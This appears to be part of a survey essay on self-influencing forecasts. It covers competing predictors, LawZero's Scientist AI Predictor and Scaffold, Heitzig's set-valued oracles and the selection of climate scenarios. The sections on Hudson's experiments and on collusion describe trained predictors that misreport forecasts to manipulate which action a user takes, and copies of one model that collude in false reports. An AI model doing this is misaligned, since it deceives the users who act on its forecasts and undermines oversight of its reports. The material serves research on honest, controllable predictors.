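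Boeken and colleagues find an exception. If the user knows that any two actions differ in value by more than some amount, an accuracy bonus smaller than that amount can't change which action the expert favours. For example, A and B differ in value by 0.55. If the expert receives 1 for a success plus half the accuracy score, an honest forecast earns 0.98 on average for A and about 0.53 for B. Without such a gap, even a small bonus could lead the expert to favour a slightly worse but more predictable action. The bonus also covers only the chosen action, so the other rows can still be false.

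Shares avoid the 2010 impossibility result because they treat outcomes differently, paying the expert more when the user does better. This requires the user to put a value on every outcome. Hudson doubts that people can do this in general, and warns that an outcome might change what the user values or how the user reports those values. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when there are several experts, nobody should be allowed to bet against the project and profit from its failure.

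These schemes also assume that the expert has no other interest in the decision, but a consultant, for example, may hope for more work if the firm expands. Craig Boutilier dropped this assumption in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), the expert again gains both from accuracy and from the actions approved on the basis of the report, but the user also chooses the approval rule. The rule that serves the user best gives the expert a reason to misreport.

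### Two predictors in competition

Hudson keeps the full table and a symmetric score, but uses at least two predictors, each of which submits a forecast for every action. The user takes the action with the best forecast from any predictor. Each predictor's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. These rewards always sum to zero, so the predictors gain no more in total from a predictable action than from an unpredictable one.

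In the example with A and B, suppose both predictors falsely report 0 for A. The user takes B, and each predictor earns zero because their scores are equal. If one of them now reports the true 0.6 for A, the user takes A. The honest predictor scores 0.76 and the other scores 0.4, so the honest one gains 0.36. Exaggerated forecasts also give each predictor a reason to deviate. If both report 0.9 for B, either can switch to the true 0.05 and gain about 0.72, because the user still believes the other's 0.9 and takes B. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are always an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. He also proves that the user takes the truly best action in every equilibrium. No symmetric rule without this zero-sum form can do the same for every user, so Hudson considers it unlikely that training would produce the right incentives by accident.

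The user has to keep believing the most favourable forecast for each action even when the predictors disagree, which may be hard in practice. Averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors, provided the user's preferences meet a standard condition of decision theory called independence, but it can fail with three. Suppose action A would succeed with probability 60% and action B with probability 55%, and all three predictors report 0% for A and 55% for B. A single predictor can raise A's average to at most 33% and lower B's to no less than 37%, so it cannot stop the user from choosing B. Two predictors acting together could gain by getting the user to choose A.

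A predictor can get away with lying about actions that the user doesn't take. If A has a 60% chance of success and B has a 5% chance, a predictor can report anything up to 60% for B without the other predictor being able to profit from exposing the lie. The user still takes A, but can't rely on the forecast for B. Larger lies about good alternatives are riskier. Suppose B's true chance is 55% and one predictor reports 5%. The other can report 61%, which leads the user to choose B, and gain about 0.25 because its forecast is much closer to the truth.

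A user who wants every row to be true could take an action on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one. In theory this makes honesty strictly best for every row, but two predictors will nearly always differ slightly, so in practice the user would be choosing actions more or less at random. Hudson's better suggestion is to choose at random only among actions that the user would be willing to take if the truth were known. Under some conditions on how the user chooses, this makes the forecasts for those actions honest, and the user never has to take a disastrous action, unlike in the scheme by Chen and colleagues.

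### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, given eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences chose an action at random, with a higher chance of choosing those with better forecasts. The training took account of how each forecast changed the user's choice, an influence that a stop-gradient removes, so the networks could have learned to manipulate that choice.

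Networks trained for accuracy alone became the most accurate about whichever action the user took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving at about that point. Under the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results improved. In Hudson's tests, competition between a network and an identical copy of itself worked about as well as competition between two slightly different forecasts made by randomly switching off parts of the same network.

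In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed this behaviour faster and more thoroughly than training that ignored the forecast's influence on the user's choice. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because they reward the more accurate predictor for getting a neglected action chosen. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts, or used more than two predictors.

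These experiments support the idea only in a simple case. The simulated user had some chance of choosing any action, except in a check that excluded the worse half, so the main results don't test a user who always takes the action with the best forecast. The networks also learned to manipulate step by step through training, and a more capable system might find other ways.

### Finding one action among a million

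A user with many possible actions can't read a forecast for each. Hudson proposes splitting the list in half and asking the predictors what would happen if the user's final choice came from one half or the other. The user keeps the better half, splits it again, and continues until one action is left. The regulator with 1,048,576 possible bulletins about twenty banks would need only 20 comparisons. The predictors have no reason to steer the early rounds, because each expects to earn zero in later rounds whichever half the user keeps.

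In an even shorter method, the user first asks one predictor, graded in the ordinary way, which bulletin the user will finally choose. The competing predictors then compare that bulletin with all the others taken together. One comparison is enough if everyone is honest and well informed.

Both methods shift work from the user to the predictors. To forecast what will happen if the regulator chooses from half a million bulletins, a predictor has to work out which one the regulator would choose, so it needs to know each bulletin's likely effects and the regulator's preferences. The regulator no longer has to write down an objective for the search, and therefore has no written objective to inspect.

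### Collusion and shared mistakes

The competition keeps predictors honest only because each can gain by exposing the others. If two predictors agree to report 0 for A, each scores zero, as it would if both were honest, so a predictor that cares only about its score has no reason to make the agreement. But if both prefer B for some other reason, they lose nothing by agreeing, provided neither breaks the agreement to gain the 0.36. Two copies of one model might well keep to it, since each could expect the other to reason the same way. A copy that expects the other to turn honest whenever it does will expect no gain from honesty.

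Hudson's proofs also assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If one predictor knows more than the other, it can use the method for exposing lies against the user. In the example where A has a 60% chance and B has a 55% chance, suppose the second predictor honestly but wrongly believes that B's chance is 5%. The first can again report 61% for B, which gains it about 0.25 and leads the user to take the worse action.

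Hudson considers this less of a concern when both predictors are part of the same model and so have the same information. But such predictors are more likely to make the same mistakes. If both wrongly believe that A has a 2% chance of success, both will honestly report 2%, the user will take B, and each predictor will earn zero. The mistake can persist indefinitely, because neither predictor sees an error to expose and the user never tries A.

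## The Scientist AI design and the choice among consistent answers

Hudson's predictors earn rewards that depend on what happens after the user acts, and they compete so that none of them gains by steering the user. Scientist AI, a design from the AI safety organisation LawZero, does not use such rewards. LawZero was founded by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has a *Predictor* that estimates probabilities and a *Scaffold* that controls what is released. The Scaffold is ordinary code that people can read and audit.

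### A predictor with no stake in the result

The Predictor answers questions of the form "how likely is y, given x?", where x and y are statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. It is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by updating a broad set of starting assumptions on a fixed body of data. Before training, the developers rewrite most texts as records of someone making a statement. For example, "The bank is sound" becomes "the bank's chairman said in March that the bank is sound", and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the chairman was right. This rewriting should keep the Predictor from imitating the aims of the people who wrote the texts.

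The training must also contain no signal from the consequences of the Predictor's answers, so developers may not reward, rank or select a version of it because of what its answers caused or were expected to cause. If a bank run follows a forecast, it can enter later training data as a recorded event, but nobody uses it to grade the forecast. The training therefore doesn't reward the Predictor for giving a false figure for one action so that the user takes a more predictable one, as paying an expert for accuracy could.

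Bengio and colleagues call this property *consequence-invariance* and define it formally. Suppose someone relabels the possible futures, leaving the past unchanged and replacing each event with one of equal prior probability. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when the questions are relabeled in the same way. Since a partly trained Predictor will make uneven errors, the requirement applies to the training process, not to every intermediate version of the Predictor.

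Their example is a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each round. The probability of a step to the right equals the forecast, except that it never falls below 25% or rises above 75%. Every forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore a fixed point. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by announcing 75% when the marker is left of +10 and 25% when it is right of +10, and every forecast would be correct. Consequence-invariance forbids this because left and right are mirror images. A forecast of 75% at −3 requires a forecast of 25% at +3, and the forecast at 0 must be 50%.

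But a predictor that announces 75% everywhere left of 0 and 25% everywhere to the right satisfies the condition, and it keeps pulling the marker back to 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They add that the protection is only as strong as the symmetries of the situation, and a bank's failure and survival are not symmetric.

### The response map inside the Predictor

A Predictor that ignored its own influence would make systematic errors, so its training covers that influence as well. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, explain that the training questions ask how likely an event would be if the system were to output q, for different values of q. For the bank, those questions and their answers make up the regulator's table. Bengio and colleagues likewise require the Predictor to answer such questions correctly. They then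 write the condition for a fixed point as:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

- y is the event, such as the bank failing within a year, and x is what the question takes as given.
- Q is the Predictor, and Q(y | x) is its probability for y given x.
- Q̃(y | x), with the tilde, is the answer that the Scaffold actually releases, which is either a number or a mark meaning "no prediction".
- do(Q̃(y | x) = q) means that someone sets the released answer to q.
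- q is the number under test. It stands on the right as the released answer and on the left as the probability that results.

The right-hand side is the Predictor's estimate of f(q), so the equation is again f(q) = q. For the bank, setting q to 0.1 gives 0.1, which satisfies the equation, while setting it to 0.4 gives 0.3, which does not.

If the Predictor conditioned on observing a released answer of 0.9, it might raise its probability that somebody had found a hole in the bank's accounts. The "do" prevents this by setting the answer to 0.9, which leaves the bank's past unchanged and affects only what happens next. The Predictor can therefore give a definite probability for every q, whether the map has three fixed points or none. Choosing an answer becomes a problem only when the Scaffold has to release one.

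The rows are still estimates. The Predictor assumes that the future works by the same causal mechanisms as the past, so its figure for an announcement of 90% depends on how people reacted to earlier warnings. Developers can also set up small artificial cases in which a forecast influences its outcome and add the results to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating these questions accurately an open problem. Heitzig raises the same difficulty for his own design, since only the report actually made can be checked against an outcome.

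If the Scaffold always releases the lowest fixed point, later data will never show what would have happened if it had released a higher one. So the Predictor has no incentive to falsify the unused rows, but retraining may do little to correct any errors in them.

### How the Scaffold may choose

If several answers satisfy the equation, the Scaffold picks one. If none does, it can release one that comes close. Bengio and colleagues require every such choice to follow explicit, audited criteria. Their examples are the Predictor's training loss, its calibration on the training data, the gap between announcement and outcome, fixed test suites, and the Predictor's own safety estimates. Using a safety estimate, for example, the Scaffold may choose the fixed point with the lower predicted probability of some designated harm.

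Most of these criteria can't break a tie between exact fixed points. The training loss and the calibration are properties of the Predictor, so they are the same whichever number the Scaffold releases, and the gap is zero at every fixed point. In the bank example, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are tied until the Scaffold compares the predicted harm. If the designated harm is the bank's failure, the Scaffold releases 0.1.

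A safety check called the Guardrail would probably lead to the same answer. Before a release, the Predictor estimates how much the answer would raise the odds of the harm, compared with releasing nothing, and the Scaffold withholds the answer if the rise in log-odds reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, it withholds any answer that multiplies the odds by about 2.7 or more. If the regulator says nothing, the odds of failure are 0.15 to 0.85, or about 0.18. Announcing 0.1 lowers them to 0.11. Announcing 0.5 raises them to 1, almost six times as high, and announcing 0.9 raises them to 9, 51 times as high, so the Scaffold would withhold both and release only 0.1.

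The epidemic warning has no fixed point. The gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is smallest when the forecast is 0.5, which leads to a probability of 0.2. A Scaffold that minimises the gap would tell the public 50% when its own Predictor gives 20%, so the argument for the Predictor's honesty doesn't cover everything the public hears.

In the variant where people take precautions only if the forecast is 0.6 or above, the gap is smallest at 0.59, which prompts no precautions. The Guardrail would still allow a forecast of 0.59, because it leaves the hospitals no worse off than no forecast would. A rule that put reducing predicted harm ahead of minimizing the gap would announce 0.6 or more.

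Fornasiere and colleagues also mention breaking ties without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the answer that commits to the least about the future. If that means the answer closest to even odds, the Scaffold would announce 0.5 for the bank, which would then have a 50% chance of failing when it could have had a 10% chance. The rule still affects the bank's chance of failing, even though it gives the system no aim.

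### Steering that belongs to the designers

When the Scaffold breaks a tie in favour of less harm, it is steering, because it selects a report for the outcome that the report will bring about. Bengio and colleagues don't deny this. They want any agency at this stage to be explicit and audited instead of hidden in the Predictor. This is an improvement over an oracle whose training happened to favour one fixed point, because an auditor can read the rule, check that the code follows it and demand a different one.

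But the regulator who asked the question still doesn't get to choose between the answers, because the designers define the harm in advance. Bengio and colleagues call identifying the right harm a very difficult normative question, and they don't resolve it. Suppose the designers choose "the bank fails", while the regulator thinks the bank is past saving and wants it closed before it loses more of its depositors' money. The Scaffold releases 0.1, the regulator publishes it, and the bank stays open. The forecast is accurate, but the regulator can't know that 0.9 would have been accurate too.

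Auditing the rule wouldn't reveal this either. An auditor who reads "prefer the lower probability of failure" knows how the Scaffold breaks ties, but not which banks had ties to break. The Scaffold could record the rejected answers and show them to the regulator, but the requirement only allows this and doesn't mandate it.

The regulator could also supply the criterion for choosing among consistent answers, as users do with Kim and Perdomo's omnipredictor. None of the listed examples is a user's own aim, but Bengio and colleagues present their requirement as sufficient for their safety argument, not as the only acceptable rule. With the user's criterion, the same Predictor and Scaffold would produce steering the user had asked for.

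### What the guarantee covers

The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it, even with the Guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the designated harm by more than a set amount. The bound is R multiplied by C. If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by similar training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

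The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 people, each over 100 critical turns of conversation, while the Predictor wrongly judges every turn safe. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

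The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, as they say, and that assumption would be generous because a single mistaken idea about how vulnerable people react could produce all 10,000 errors together. They argue that C is small because, without a signal from consequences, nothing directly pushes training towards dangerous Predictors. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, but they couldn't by themselves certify that it is small.

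The theorem also gives little assurance about the choice between fixed points. It concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but a modest error in one row could make the Scaffold announce the wrong figure for a bank. If that error came from too little data about depositors, the guarantee would not cover it, because it excludes honest mistakes.

The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious questions, or the interaction of several Predictors, such as two that forecast the same market. The paper lists requirements for a method of rewriting the training data but doesn't provide a finished method, and it reports no experiments with a trained Scientist AI.

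The guarantee also doesn't stop anyone from making the Predictor part of an agent. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin how this could work. The Predictor estimates how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent acts on those estimates. This is the next stage of Bengio's research, and he doesn't regard it as a loophole. He believes that similar mathematics can give such an agent similar guarantees.

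Even so, the same step turned Karnofsky's map software from a tool into an agent, and someone with worse intentions could leave out the safety goal. *AI Safety* (2026), which is favourable to the design, treats the Predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

### A report fixed by a rule

Heitzig would remove the choice that Bengio and colleagues leave to the Scaffold. The counterfactual oracle does this by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, but Heitzig objects that this premise becomes false as soon as the user reads the answer. A startup founder who hears that she would have a 40% chance of success if she never learned the forecast has now learned it, so the 40% applies to a situation she isn't in. Heitzig objects to an oracle choosing among several answers that would all come true, but he doesn't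 mind forecasts influencing people, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

He therefore has the oracle report a set of probabilities, C, instead of a single probability. The response map f is now defined for every such set, and f(C) is the probability that results from announcing C. The empty set, ∅, stands for a refusal to answer, and f(∅) is the baseline.

Requiring only that the outcome lie somewhere in the announced set is too weak. For the bank, "anything from 0 to 1" passes but is useless. The set containing only 0.1 also passes, as does the set containing only 0.9. Neither contains a smaller set that passes, so the oracle would still have to choose between them.

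Heitzig's stronger requirement takes account of what people do with a range. Someone who hears "10% to 40%" may settle on 10%, or on the upper half, and act on that. He calls a set *strongly self-consistent* if it contains exactly the outcomes that such readings could produce:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Here C′ ranges over every subset of C, including the empty set and C itself. However people narrow the report down, the outcome lies within it, and every value in the report could result from some reading.

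To find such a set, Heitzig defines an operator, F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}, which takes any set and returns all the outcomes that its readings could produce. The strongly self-consistent sets are the ones that F leaves unchanged. A larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one, so enlarging C never removes outcomes from F(C). Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved that such an operator always has a *least fixed point*, an unchanged set contained in all the others, and this is the set the oracle reports.

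Unlike Simon's argument about election forecasts, this one doesn't need continuity, so it also works for the epidemic. If the authority refuses to answer, the probability that the hospitals overflow is 0.9. Announcing 0.9 lowers it to 0.2, and announcing 0.2 leaves it at 0.9. Suppose people who hear "either 20% or 90%" may or may not take the precautions, so the probability is again one of those two numbers. The oracle's answer is the set {0.2, 0.9}, which is correct even though no single number is. But the authority can't tell from this answer that a warning leads to 0.2 and that saying nothing leads to 0.9.

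### From the baseline to an equilibrium

In Heitzig's startup example, the founder and her investors both hear a forecast of her chance of success. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be correct once announced, though 0.8 is unstable. Her baseline chance is 0.4, and an ambiguous answer unsettles her and pulls her chance towards that baseline. If the announced range C has midpoint m and width w, and g(m) is her chance when m alone is announced, then her chance when C is announced is f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

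The search for the least fixed point starts from the empty set, whose only outcome is 0.40. The set {0.40} has two readings, no answer and "40%", and the second leads to 0.31. The set {0.40, 0.31} has four readings, which lead to 0.40, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.23. With further steps, the new values approach 0.10.

The final answer is a fractured set containing every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40. It includes the fixed point at 0.1 but not those at 0.8 and 0.9, because the search began below the unstable point at 0.8 and moved down. Heitzig also offers an *even-handed* answer, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every single-number fixed point. For the founder, this is the whole interval [0.10, 0.90]. Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules a real modelling decision and leaves open which is better.

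A fractured set is awkward to report, so he also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. Its least answer runs from the baseline to the equilibrium a forecaster would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly announcing the last outcome, provided two conditions hold. The first is that the outcome changes continuously with the announced number and never falls when that number rises. The second is that announcing a range never leads to an outcome beyond those that the single numbers in the range would produce. The founder example violates the second condition, because ambiguity pulls her outcome towards 0.4 even when every number in the range would lead to a lower outcome.

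The bank meets both conditions if depositors react to a range no more strongly than they would to some number within it. The probability is 15% when the oracle announces nothing, and repeated announcements starting from there settle at 10%, so the oracle would report "10% to 15%".

If a bad headline had raised the baseline to 52%, repeated announcements would climb to 90%, and the oracle would report "52% to 90%". Announcing 52% leads to a 54% probability of failure, so depositors who heard this range would make the probability at least 54%, although an announcement of 10% would have come true. Near the tipping point, a small change in the baseline also changes the report sharply. A baseline of 49% gives "10% to 49%", and one of 51% gives "51% to 90%". Nobody can manipulate this rule to serve an aim, but following it could still start a bank run.

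Heitzig defends leaving out the equilibria beyond the tipping point on the grounds that someone who starts at the baseline and keeps announcing the last outcome won't reach them. That is a good reason if the user only wants to know where things are heading, but not if the user could announce 10% and wants to know whether that would work.

### One number, a set or the map

Heitzig's formulas also give the founder's chances after each kind of report:

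| What the founder and her investors hear | Her chance of success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 40% |
| "10%" | 10% |
| "80%" | 80% |
| "90%" | 90% |
| "100%" | 95% |
| the least answer, 10% to about 26% and scattered points up to 40% | about 22% |
| the even-handed answer, "10% to 90%" | about 41% |

Giving the lowest consistent answer cuts the founder's chance almost in half compared with giving no answer. Heitzig calls both rules agency-neutral because neither leaves the oracle a choice. But a programmer who gives the oracle the first rule instead of the second lowers the founder's chance by more than 18 percentage points.

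Suppose an incubator, a firm that supports startups, asks for the forecast and decides what to tell the founder and her investors. A Scaffold that counts a failed startup as a harm would give it 90%. If the designers' list of harms covers only things like escape from human oversight, an example from Bengio and colleagues, the harm criterion probably wouldn't separate the three fixed points, and another audited rule would have to choose among them. In either case the incubator gets one number that will be accurate if announced and, like the regulator, doesn't learn about the other two.

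The even-handed set shows the incubator that the outcome could lie anywhere from 10% to 90%, but not which outcome each announcement would lead to. It looks just like the wide range an ordinary forecaster gives when they know little about a company. The incubator might conclude that nobody can predict much about the startup, even though the Predictor can predict precisely what each announcement would do. The least answer conveys even less, because it leaves out the high outcomes.

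With the full map, the incubator would see that 10% and 90% are both true announcements with very different results. It would also see that announcing 100%, which is false by five points, gives the founder a slightly better chance than any true announcement. The map is the most informative of the three reports, and the only one that shows how much a false announcement would improve the outcome.

Heitzig's oracle needs an even larger map to compute its short answer. In whole percentages, it could announce 101 single numbers, 5,151 intervals or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets. Under the conditions of his interval theorem, the oracle avoids most of this work because it needs only the baseline and the outcomes of a few single announcements. Without those conditions, the Predictor has to forecast how people would react to reports that hardly anyone has ever heard, such as "10% to 26%, or perhaps 31%".

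Heitzig offers his construction to Bengio and colleagues as a tie-break that needs no judgement about harm, but notes that it doesn't quite fit, since their Scaffold releases one output and his oracle reports a set. He also suggests using sets in the Guardrail. If the estimate of harm were a range instead of a single number, the system could use the upper end of the range to decide whether to release an answer, withhold it or refer the case to someone else.

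The founder's figures also illustrate Heitzig's two objections to a bare list of every possible outcome. Single-number announcements alone give outcomes from 5% to 95%, a range too wide to help the incubator unless each outcome is listed with its announcement, as in the response map. If people heard "5% to 95%", the outcome would fall between about 7.5% and 93% however they narrowed the range down, so announcing the list wouldn't reproduce it. This second objection applies to the map only if the audience hears what it contains. An incubator that reads the map in private and announces "90%" gets the outcome listed for that announcement.

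## Climate and epidemic scenarios: who decides what is on the menu

Governments already work with tables that look like response maps. Climate modellers estimate how much the planet would warm under different emissions paths, and epidemiologists estimate how many people would go to hospital under different vaccination campaigns. In both fields, modellers report the expected outcome under each condition and leave the choice to governments.

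These tables give outcomes for different policies and conditions, such as a carbon price or a new variant of a virus, so they are conditional forecasts, not maps from announcements to outcomes. We can't use them to judge whether a regulator could safely use a map of depositors' reactions. But they show how people reduce a huge number of possible futures to a menu short enough to read, and how much they decide before the user sees anything.

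### From 2,266 scenarios to 97

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions. For its part of the Sixth Assessment, published in 2022, the group collected scenarios research teams had produced with *integrated assessment models*. These computer models project how energy use, land use and emissions might develop under given assumptions about population, economic growth, technology costs and climate policy.

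Kikstra (2022) describes an open call that ran for 22 months and brought in 2,266 global scenarios. Vetting then removed those that didn't meet the reporting standards or whose figures fell outside accepted ranges. According to the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Working Group III*, 1,686 scenarios passed, and 1,202 of these had enough data to sort by temperature, using simple climate models. The lowest-warming category, which limits warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, had 97 scenarios, and the category likely to stay below 2°C had 311.

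The 97 make up 8% of the sorted scenarios, but this doesn't mean the world has an 8% chance of such low warming. A scenario is in the collection because a team chose to run it. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that hosts the database, notes that most of the scenarios came from model comparison projects, in which several teams work on the same questions. A future that no project covered may have no scenarios, however likely or attractive it is.

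The uneven numbers also affect the summary figures that governments read. If one team had supplied 49 nearly identical scenarios out of the 97, the median for the category would be that team's figure. Vetting wouldn't catch this, because each of the 49 could be sound.

For the next assessment, scientists are again inviting modellers to submit scenarios. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* stresses that the IPCC did not issue this call. This lets the IPCC assess scenarios without producing them, but it also means that no government body is accountable for gaps in the collection.

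### Experts as map-makers

In 1990 the IPCC decided that its work should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) proposes a way to do this, in which experts, like map-makers, chart several routes with the practical consequences and side effects of each, and governments choose among them. Edenhofer had first-hand experience of the difficulty from co-chairing Working Group III for the IPCC's previous assessment.

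*A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), adds that the map should also cover other aims, such as food, energy security and reducing poverty. If a route would do serious harm, governments should reconsider the goal as well as the route. Suppose a government wants to limit warming to 1.5°C as cheaply as possible, and the map shows that the cheapest route uses land that now grows food. The government might decide to pay more or to accept more warming. Kim and Perdomo's omnipredictor takes the user's aim as given and has no step for reconsidering it.

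In a German essay from the same year, *Ausbruch aus dem stahlharten Gehäuse der Hörigkeit*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch recall the sociologist Max Weber's warning that experts can sway politicians by presenting a proposal as if it had no alternative. A map with several routes guards against this only if the routes differ in substance. If every route to low warming depends on the same untested technology, governments have fewer real choices than there are routes.

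### How carbon removal got onto the map

*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) argues that something like this happened. Until 2007 the IPCC relied on scenarios that described how societies might develop without any climate policy. That year, experts met to plan a new set that would represent the published research. Each new scenario, or pathway, would be defined by its *radiative forcing* in 2100, the extra heating from human activity, measured in watts per square metre. The experts had to decide whether forcing in the lowest pathway should reach 2.9 or 2.6.

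Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, so it was hardly representative, and even that group had doubts about whether it was feasible. But Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving it out would itself prescribe policy, because it would remove that future from scientific and political consideration. A special committee checked the pathway's assumptions, logic and calculations, and four modelling groups reproduced it. The committee then recommended including it.

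The 2.6 pathway relied on *bioenergy with carbon capture and storage*. Crops absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, power stations burn them, and operators capture the carbon dioxide and bury it. Nobody had tested this at anything near the required scale, and all four reproductions relied on it too. Their agreement shows that different models reach the same answer from similar assumptions, but leaves open whether anyone could find the land for the crops and persuade the people living on it.

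Beck and Mahony argue that such pathways have a "world-making" power. The 2.6 pathway seemed to prove that the world could still limit warming to 2°C, which informed the Paris Agreement of 2015. It also made carbon removal look like a normal policy option, perhaps in place of deeper immediate cuts. That would leave the removal to later generations and let high-emitting countries do less in the meantime. If Beck and Mahony are right, publishing the pathways changed what governments were prepared to consider, and none of the pathways accounted for that effect.

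Meinshausen and Hare's argument answers part of the criticism, because a list without the 2.6 pathway would also have steered governments. Modellers can also reply that they stated the limits of their models. Beck and Mahony accept this, but say that the caveats often get lost before the results reach the people who use them. Braunreiter (2021) likewise warns that policymakers can implicitly accept a model's assumptions without recognising how much depends on them. In response to the criticism, the IPCC has worked to make its scenario data and assumptions easier to inspect. For its report on 1.5°C of warming, it also planned to assess whether the technologies that the models favour are feasible.

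It is hard to say how much difference the low pathway made, because nobody can know how the Paris negotiations would have gone without it. Policymakers, especially in the European Union, were already asking for a low pathway before the IPCC chose one, so governments had partly requested the option they were later given.

### Seven scenarios for the next round

The most detailed climate models need so much computing time that they can run only a few scenarios. A group called ScenarioMIP chooses these scenarios for each round of an international modelling project, now in its seventh round, CMIP7. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven scenarios for this round.

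Scientists led the selection. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, it began in June 2023 with a workshop in Reading that about 40 scientists attended in person and another 40 online. A steering committee of 20 then drafted the design. An advisory group of about 80 people commented on the draft, and other scientists and users could comment in open reviews.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimated the warming in each scenario with a simple climate model. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

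| Scenario | Main assumption | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
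| Very Low | Back to about 1.5°C by 2100, with as little overshoot as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then very large carbon removal | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |

The previous set of scenarios spanned 1.5°C to 4.7°C of warming on the same model. ScenarioMIP dropped its top scenario, SSP5-8.5, because renewable energy has become cheap, many countries now have climate policies, and recent emissions have been lower than that scenario assumed. It also dropped the baselines that assumed no climate policy. Even the lowest scenario can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C, because emissions have kept rising for too long. The new set includes more delayed action, with three scenarios in which deep emissions cuts come late.

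The highest scenario is now lower partly because the world has changed and partly because designers choose scenarios differently. Hausfather puts the gap between SSP5-8.5 and the path under current policies at roughly 1.7°C, and attributes about 0.7°C of it to real progress. The rest arises because SSP5-8.5 was never very likely. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) explains that the designers of its forerunner, RCP8.5, wanted a set covering 99% of published scenarios. Their successors instead asked whether a scenario was plausible, meaning that its chance of happening was more than negligible. Van Vuuren and colleagues call this a subjective judgement and give no probabilities.

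*Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (Pielke, 2026) traces doubts about the old scenario's assumptions to a 1995 paper by Jesse Ausubel, who pointed out that the world had been getting more energy from each tonne of carbon since 1900. RealClimate describes the replacement as a routine update that modellers had planned for years. Donald Trump, however, said "good riddance" to the old scenario (Carbon Brief, *Factcheck*, 2026).

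Readers can easily mistake the removal of a scenario for evidence that the danger has fallen. The new High scenario could still bring more than 4°C of warming by 2100 if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate, and its temperatures keep rising after 2100. An engineer designing a sea wall who read only the central figures would see the worst case fall from 4.7°C to 3.3°C, and might build the wall too low.

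Judgements about what is feasible can also affect what governments attempt. The claim that 1.5°C is now out of reach without overshoot is hard to call self-fulfilling, because it rests largely on past emissions. But governments help decide how fast countries can cut emissions from now on. If they read the Very Low scenario as the limit of what is possible, they may not try to go faster.

Carbon removal is still an option, and Hausfather finds that every scenario that limits warming relies heavily on it. By 2150, total removal reaches 655 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in Very Low, or about 16 years of emissions at today's rate, and 2,360 billion tonnes in Low-to-Negative. Very Low also relies on other measures, including lower energy demand and changes in diet.

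How much carbon removal a model uses depends partly on its *discount rate*, the rate at which it marks down future costs. At 5% a year, £1,000 spent on removal in 50 years counts as £87 today, while at 2% it counts as £372. A higher rate therefore makes it look cheaper to leave removal until later. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rate affects when emissions are cut, and so fairness between generations.

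They don't otherwise build different views of fairness into the scenarios, because climate models respond to the world's total emissions of carbon dioxide, whichever country they come from. That is a sensible way to choose inputs for a climate model, but a government that wants to know who would bear the cost of each pathway needs other studies.

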